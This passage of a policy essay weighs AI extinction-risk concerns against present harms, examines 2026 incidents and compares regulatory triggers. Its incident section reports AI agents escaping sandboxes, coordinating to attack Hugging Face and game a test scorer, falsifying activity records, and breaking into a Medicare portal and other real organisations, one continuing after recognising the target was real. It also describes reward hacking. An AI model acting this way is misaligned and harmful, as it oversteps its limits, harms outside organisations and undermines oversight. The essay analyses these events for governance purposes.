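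In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors wrote that gradual disempowerment was worrying partly because it increased the risk of an AI takeover, much as races between developers do. An AI system that already ran the power stations, the tax office and half the army could take over more easily because it would already control much of what it needed.

### What supporters still have to show

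These arguments give governments good reason to work on both problems, but they don't establish that the same measures will help with both. To show that, supporters need examples of shared remedies that work in practice. An audit regime, for instance, would have to find discrimination in an employer's software and also catch a frontier model concealing its abilities. A liability law would have to change both how developers test their models and how deployers treat the public. Brauner and Chan's proposals are plausible, but they don't provide evidence that such remedies work.

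Supporters also need to show that few important remedies interfere with each other. Their position would be hard to defend if the measures that did most to keep AI under control regularly made the controllers less accountable. One such measure would not refute it, because lawmakers could redesign or drop the measure. Kasirzadeh's plan for central supervision of advanced AI raises this accountability problem, since the officials who decided which countries and companies could build such systems would be among the most powerful people in the world.

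## Whether concern about one danger draws attention from the other

Even if the two dangers have common causes, people who work on one may be taking attention from the other. Riedl made this rationing claim about research funding in 2023. The full distraction argument is that public talk of extinction makes people worry more about extinction and less about biased software or lost jobs, and that foundations and legislators respond to this shift in concern. Foundations move their grants, and legislators hold hearings on superintelligence when they might otherwise have held them on police use of facial recognition.

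Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail. A lobbyist who persuades one committee chair can also change what a legislature does without changing public opinion, so surveys that show no shift in public concern cannot refute the whole argument.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues examined the popular form of the argument, according to which talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets their companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claimed effect, they asked whether it was real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms.

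Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than warnings about AI's dangers do. AI executives already had money and influence before they gave such warnings, and executives in industries such as tobacco have usually played down the risks of their products. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about catastrophic risks drew attention away from present harms.

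Risto Uuk and his colleagues judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but conceded that some distraction was possible. For example, removing biased text from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing about loss of control. One governor's decisions are weak evidence about politicians in general. Uuk may also have an interest in the conclusion, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but people who make the distraction argument can have interests too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also urged people to concentrate on current problems. A company that builds frontier models might find it convenient for people to focus on either current problems or future ones.

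### What frightening headlines do to readers

Talk of extinction can change minds. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development from 50% to 70%. But people who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and most of the public hears much less about the subject. In the news coverage analyzed in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks accounted for 6.7% of the North American sample, compared with 50.9% for broader societal risks, and for 9.0% of the European sample.

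Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether greater concern about extinction from AI reduces concern about its present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The first study asked how capable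 AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so the second study asked about those separately. The third study repeated all three questions.

The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the P values for the number of tests. By convention, an effect counts as statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05.

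| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
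| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study they also made readers think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The only result that points towards distraction came from the second study, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Half the participants in the second study were British and all those in the third were American, so the effect could still exist only among British readers.

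Hoes and Gilardi call the effects on immediate harms mixed and report no consistent evidence of distraction. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, although he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. He also thought campaigners on the two dangers had helped each other's causes, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

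The experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another, whereas a committee chair with time for one more hearing has to choose between topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites an opposing view from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

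### Jobs and children before extinction

Campaigners must choose which warnings to give. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling messages from a different set of four.

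Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. But a high score may not lead to action. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The test cannot show that concern about jobs displaces concern about extinction, because it made people choose between the themes even if they feared both. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own earlier survey, people in five countries ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change and unemployment. Both camps may therefore gain more from making AI a higher public priority than from competing with each other for attention.

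Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophes, and they hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for broader regulation. This depends on the two concerns complementing each other. They have a sensible reason to expect that, since someone who has learned one way AI can go wrong has more cause to listen to the next warning. But a politician could satisfy worried parents with a law on children's chatbots without regulating frontier developers.

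### Grants and searches in 2023

For funding, Swoboda and colleagues rely on older indicators, which Erich Grunewald collected in late 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

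Google searches for prominent critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. Copyright may have been an exception. In a simple statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, greater interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses, so these issues remained part of federal policy despite the new fear of extinction.

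These figures make an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms implausible, but they don't rule out a slower decline. Foundations often take months to decide on grants, so they may have planned some of the August grants before the extinction statement. They might also have given more without it. The policy evidence is also dated, because the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election, as *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

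### What lawmakers write about

Legislative time is scarce. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that several federal AI measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. They also analysed which risks appeared in 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. Migineishvili and colleagues did the same for the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI.

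| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents that cover it in detail | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 44% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 16% |

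Federal documents mentioned discrimination more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, and no state report discussed the latter. If talk of extinction had taken over lawmakers' agendas, the reverse should be true. The federal evidence is less clear if the same concern includes dangerous capabilities, which either a criminal or a misaligned system could use. More federal documents mentioned these capabilities than mentioned discrimination.

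Power centralisation received the least coverage of the six in federal documents, and only one document covered it in detail. Yet *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and 23.5% put it among their three greatest concerns for the next five years. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. People who fear AI-enabled coups therefore have a stronger case that their concern is neglected in Washington than people who fear discrimination do.

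The federal counts give a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order and leave out general laws that do not mention AI, such as anti-discrimination laws. An AI model classified the documents, and the period covered ended before the attacks of 2026. Above all, the totals combine six years, so they cannot show whether one subject grew at another's expense.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

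Public bodies have to choose what their staff will study, and the British government did so openly in February 2025. It had founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced AI, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said in a statement, quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

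Loss of control remained within the institute's remit. A ministerial statement that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. But the institute explicitly excluded an important part of the other danger. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* includes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, among the critics.

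Two facts make this weaker evidence of distraction than it appears. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Fortune (2025) quoted its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, little work on bias was lost. The government also justified the change on grounds of national security and economic growth, not the danger of extinction. AI Now objected instead to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. On that reading, a focus on security had displaced scrutiny of the state's own power.

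### Trading one protection for another

The best counterexample to the idea that concerns about AI reinforce each other comes from Congress. AI companies and their allies had sought preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. After the effort failed again in late 2025, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* called preemption "dead in the water" without a meaningful federal substitute. Anyone who still wanted it had to offer something in return.

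In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set safety rules for frontier developers and preempt state laws. AI safety groups favoured the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while a technology trade group objected to its audits. Unions, consumer advocates and other civil society groups opposed it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In their letter, published by Check My Ads, they warned that companies would claim that almost any state AI law, including those on civil rights, child safety and fraud, regulated "development".

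If they are right, Congress would be giving up protection against one danger to get protection against the other. Surveys of public concern would not detect this, because voters could care equally about both dangers while negotiators gave up protection against one. But the two camps do not divide neatly over the bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

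In some states, bills on present harms have fared better than bills on frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or lost provisions under federal pressure, while child-safety measures advanced. Trump's executive order against state AI laws exempted child safety, so legislators turned to companion chatbots as a safer subject. White House opposition, rather than parents' concern about child safety, held back the frontier bills.

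Congress could avoid trading preemption of state laws for frontier safety rules by voting on the two separately. But the safety rules might then fail if some of their votes would have come from members who mainly wanted to get rid of state laws.

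## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 were failures of models or of organisations

Legislators who trade one kind of protection for another need to know which would have prevented the harm that has already happened. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. If a careful company would have suffered the same incident, the fault lies with the model alone, and system-directed rules would be enough. Actor-directed rules would be enough if the fault lies with the organisation alone, meaning that any equally capable model would have done the same thing in the same conditions.

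### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to see what its models could do. An experimental model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible.

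On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents gained administrator-level access to parts of its live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

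Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked another company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had not built. Agents joined in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

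OpenAI had several chances to stop them. In May, employees saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet by another route.

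Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July, and told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, somebody had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed the connection.

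### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. In each run, the model was supposed to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

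Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models behaved once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In its reasoning, the model had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, an internal research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company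 was unconnected to the exercise.

The earliest of these breaches dated from April, so Anthropic took up to three months to find them. It had identified all three by 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had still not reached one of the organisations, and the other two had not noticed the breaches themselves.

### The Medicare portal

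In June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read internal program files and settings.

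OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" and the agent's contact with other Australian sites "entirely normal". The documents released later make the second description look too generous, given the failed attempt at the health institute.

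OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

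### Four links in each incident

Each incident involved something the model did, something the company had set up or neglected, a delay before anyone at the company noticed, and a decision about whom to tell.

| Link | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did without being told to | Agents left their sandbox, cooperated and attacked another company | Models attacked real organisations in place of fictional ones, and one continued after recognising this | The agent broke in after the portal refused it some information |
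| What the company had set up or left undone | Some impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and a shared service; tests continued after warnings | Internet access that nobody had checked for; too little monitoring | An agent without the usual safeguards; no effective review at the time |
| How long detection took | 9 days from the first break-in, with warning signs since May | Up to about three months | Up to 54 days |
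| Who was told, and when | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Irregular and the organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July | Services Australia on 10 September, the public on 24 September |

In Anthropic's tests, the company made the same mistake each time, but the models responded differently. One carried on, another reached the right conclusion but then rejected it, and the newest stopped. The model therefore made a difference. However, the exercises were not identical, Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, and even the newest model broke into a company before it stopped.

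After the July attack, OpenAI made the opposite comparison by changing the conditions in which its models worked. It measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the sparse instructions used in research and then with the instructions and software that accompany its public products. With the product instructions and software, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the earlier rate. The company's choices therefore mattered too, although the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

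Even the first link in the table is partly the company's doing, because training shapes what a model does. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI's later review found that it had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. A more careful company would reward less cheating, but OpenAI says the problem is present in all current frontier language models, so care has not been enough to eliminate it anywhere.

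### Which rule could have broken which link

Nobody can rerun the incidents under different laws, so any answer is an inference from the timelines.

A law requiring tests before a model's release would probably have prevented none of the three incidents. The main model in the July attack was never going to be released, and the Medicare agent was internal. The other breaches happened during the kind of test that such a law would require. To find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a developer has to remove some safeguards and tell it to attack something. A law that required these tests without requiring developers to contain the tests could cause more incidents.

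A test that developers had to pass before using a model internally would have had a better chance, provided it measured what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI created such a test after the attack. Since its models' cheating and probing increased during training, a check partway through might have revealed the problem before July.

Security duties fit the second link best. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. A legal duty to check would have had to cover Irregular as well. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, responders would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

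But stopping one run might not have been enough. OpenAI took the shared service offline in early July, and its agents escaped again almost as soon as the tests resumed. Containment would also have helped little in the Medicare case, because the agent needed the internet to do its research. Somebody would have had to watch what it did online, or the model would have had to accept a refusal.

An independent evaluator with access to OpenAI's security alerts could have challenged the decision of 27 June, but one that saw only finished models would not have known about it. Outside evaluators can make mistakes too. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, an outside evaluator, noticed that the test machines were online.

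The effect of a reporting deadline depends on which event triggers it. If companies had been required to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. It would also have made no difference to Hugging Face, which OpenAI told on the day it made the connection. If the duty had also covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report on about 8 July that agents had taken control of one of its own services. An official could then have asked why the tests had already restarted.

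Liability could influence all four links by making carelessness expensive. But compensation depends on damage, and the Medicare breach caused very little. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences for it. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, not because they had found that no crime occurred.

A penalty for carelessness would depend less on the size of the loss. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a "failure to prevent" offence that an Australian government review suggested in November. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove something about both the model and the organisation.

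### The pauses that followed

The companies also responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down everything that used the experimental model or its close relatives. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version that was still running. A company that wants to stop a model may therefore have trouble finding every copy, which would also be a problem for anyone enforcing a ban.

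Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models went further. These pauses are evidence that companies can still switch off models that misbehave, but most came only after outsiders had been harmed.

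### Rogue agents or ordinary negligence

On one reading, these incidents are important because of how the models behaved. OpenAI calls the July attack the first that a group of automated agents is known to have launched without authorisation. The agents divided up work, and some gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Many companies configure networks badly, but ordinary software on those networks does not search for a way out and recruit help.

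Security professionals have tended to see a more familiar failure. In August, IANS, a research firm that advises them, published *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, which points to missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise stresses signs that the company failed to act on. This is close to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who think known methods of control would have prevented the attack. Their view gains support from OpenAI's own claim that its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

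The case for blaming organisational negligence is strongest for Anthropic's tests. The company calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Anthropic sells the model and so benefits from this diagnosis, but the facts mostly support it, because Claude had been given false information and told to attack. Opus 4.7 is the exception, because it continued after recognising that its target was real. A person who did that in a training exercise would still be blamed, even if the organisers had been careless.

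Both the model and the organisation failed in the Hugging Face attack. Better management would probably have prevented it, but the same management would have been far less dangerous with a model that gave up on impossible tasks. In the Medicare case, the break-in was mainly the model's failure, since the portal had denied the agent access, but OpenAI was entirely responsible for the 29 days between its record of the breach and its email. These two failures needed different rules, because a reporting duty could not have prevented the break-in and rules on AI systems could not have shortened the delay.

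The balance may also change as models improve. Careless companies will cause fewer breaches if newer models reliably stop when they recognise a real target, as Anthropic's did once. But precautions that would have worked in July may fail if models become better at escaping and at hiding their actions. Three incidents are too few to tell which is happening.

### Who investigated, and who looked

Most of what is known about the incidents comes from the companies involved. The Hugging Face incident is the best documented because the victim published its own technical account. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's report adds an outside view of the agents' behaviour but does not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies, so the explanation of why staff let the tests continue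 in June comes only from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They admit they knew while drafting that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months.

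The incidents also came to light through searches that might never have started. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's own wider review uncovered the Medicare breach. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. There could still be one, since a developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched its records. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so a company that checked only a small sample would very likely have missed them.

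Australia's government has also been investigating itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia, the agency that missed the breach, among the bodies that carried out the review. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

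## Whether one set of laws can govern both developers and their systems

The incidents of 2026 gave legislators reason to regulate both AI companies and their models. To impose any duty, they must first decide who has to obey it. A law's trigger is the condition that brings someone under it, and most proposals for regulating AI use one of three. A model trigger depends on how a developer made the AI, usually on how much computing the training took. A use trigger depends on what a deployer does with AI, such as choosing between job applicants or identifying suspects for the police. An entity trigger depends on the organisation itself, for example how much it spends on AI research.

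A single law can govern both developers and their systems, provided that its trigger covers the right organisations, because the trigger does not determine which duties the law imposes. For example, Congress could cover every company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI and require each one to test its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. That would combine an entity trigger with a duty about AI systems.

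### Computing thresholds

SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined its scope by model, covering those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers ordinary models, so an amendment also limited the bill to models whose training computation cost at least $100 million.

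In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue that such thresholds measure the wrong thing. They point to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

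Even counting the operations is difficult. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The model exceeds the threshold only in states that count the operations used to generate the data. It is also unclear whether to count the operations from a training run that crashed and was restarted. If a covered model designs a successor that takes much less computing to train, legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the successor too.

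A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company could avoid such a law by never testing for the ability. The objection is serious, but legislators can still ban the release of dangerous models if they require every large developer to run the test and apply the ban to models that fail.

### Lists of uses

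Laws that apply according to how a system is used suit the harms that deployers cause. A law on automated hiring covers an employer whether it uses a fifty-dollar program or a model trained for months on ten thousand chips. A law on automated debt collection could have covered Robodebt, whose software was far too simple to meet any computing threshold.

Rules about particular uses of AI suit frontier risks much less well. If a model learns during training to hide its actions, a hospital that uses it will probably not notice and could not fix the problem. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use AI that can do almost anything. A list of dangerous uses of AI in government would probably not have included research into spending on medicine, which is what OpenAI's agent was doing when it broke into the Medicare portal.

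Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider use-based laws surprisingly burdensome. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI that makes decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. A company would have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for each such use. The bill also counted the smaller choices leading up to a decision as decisions. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

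That is a good criticism of HB 1709, but a narrower bill could cover only the final choice of whom to hire. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments may be reasonable when a bank or an insurer lets AI decide on loans or claims. Their proposal applies only to the most advanced general-purpose systems and leaves ordinary software that screens applicants or recognises faces to other laws.

### Regulating the company

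They propose that the main trigger for frontier regulation should be the company. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim for models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person, so a carmaker that spent the same amount on self-driving software would probably not qualify. The figure is only an illustration, and legislators could count spending on computing instead.

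The idea of regulating companies rather than individual products comes from finance. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They regulate banks largely as organisations, because one failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because some dangers come from how a company is run rather than from the properties of a model. A company might let a spy steal the secret of a new training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release.

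An entity trigger also removes the need to define a new model. Companies constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so requiring a safety report for each "new model" leads to arguments about which changes count. A covered company could instead report every few months on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or using. Companies at the frontier change less often than their models, and ordinary legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Small companies would be exempt, and the government could concentrate its few experts on the five to ten American companies that build frontier AI.

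A company might try to stay below a spending threshold for regulation by splitting its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they lack a good solution for small developers. If a model well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, a law that applies only to developers that spend heavily will not cover the company that trained it. They worry that strict limits on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, since new dangers will probably appear there first. That is reasonable,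 but it means entity-based regulation would give early warning of new dangers without fully protecting against them.

As AI budgets grow, a spending threshold of $1 billion will also start to cover companies further from the frontier, much as a computing threshold does, though probably more slowly. Legislators can combine triggers to reduce these errors. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, for example, covers companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

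### A model that never leaves the company

The differences between triggers matter most when a company never releases its model. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research and trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. It uses the model only internally, running thousands of copies to trade shares and write the code for the next model. The table compares this case with four others, assuming a model trigger of 10^26 operations, a use trigger that covers hiring and policing, and an entity trigger of $1 billion.

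| Case | Model trigger | Use trigger | Entity trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, model of 6 × 10^25 operations, internal use only | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Large developer, model of 2 × 10^26 operations, internal use only | Caught if the law counts training, missed if it counts only release | Missed | Caught |
| Company spending $300 million a year, model of 2 × 10^26 operations, on public sale | Caught | Missed unless someone uses it for hiring or policing | Missed |
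| Company spending $50 million a year, small model that can help design a weapon | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Police force using simple face recognition | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Only the entity trigger covers the first case, and the law must also include a duty that applies to internal use, such as testing the model before employees give it access to the company's code. If the law only requires a report when a model goes on sale, a developer that uses its model only internally has nothing to report.

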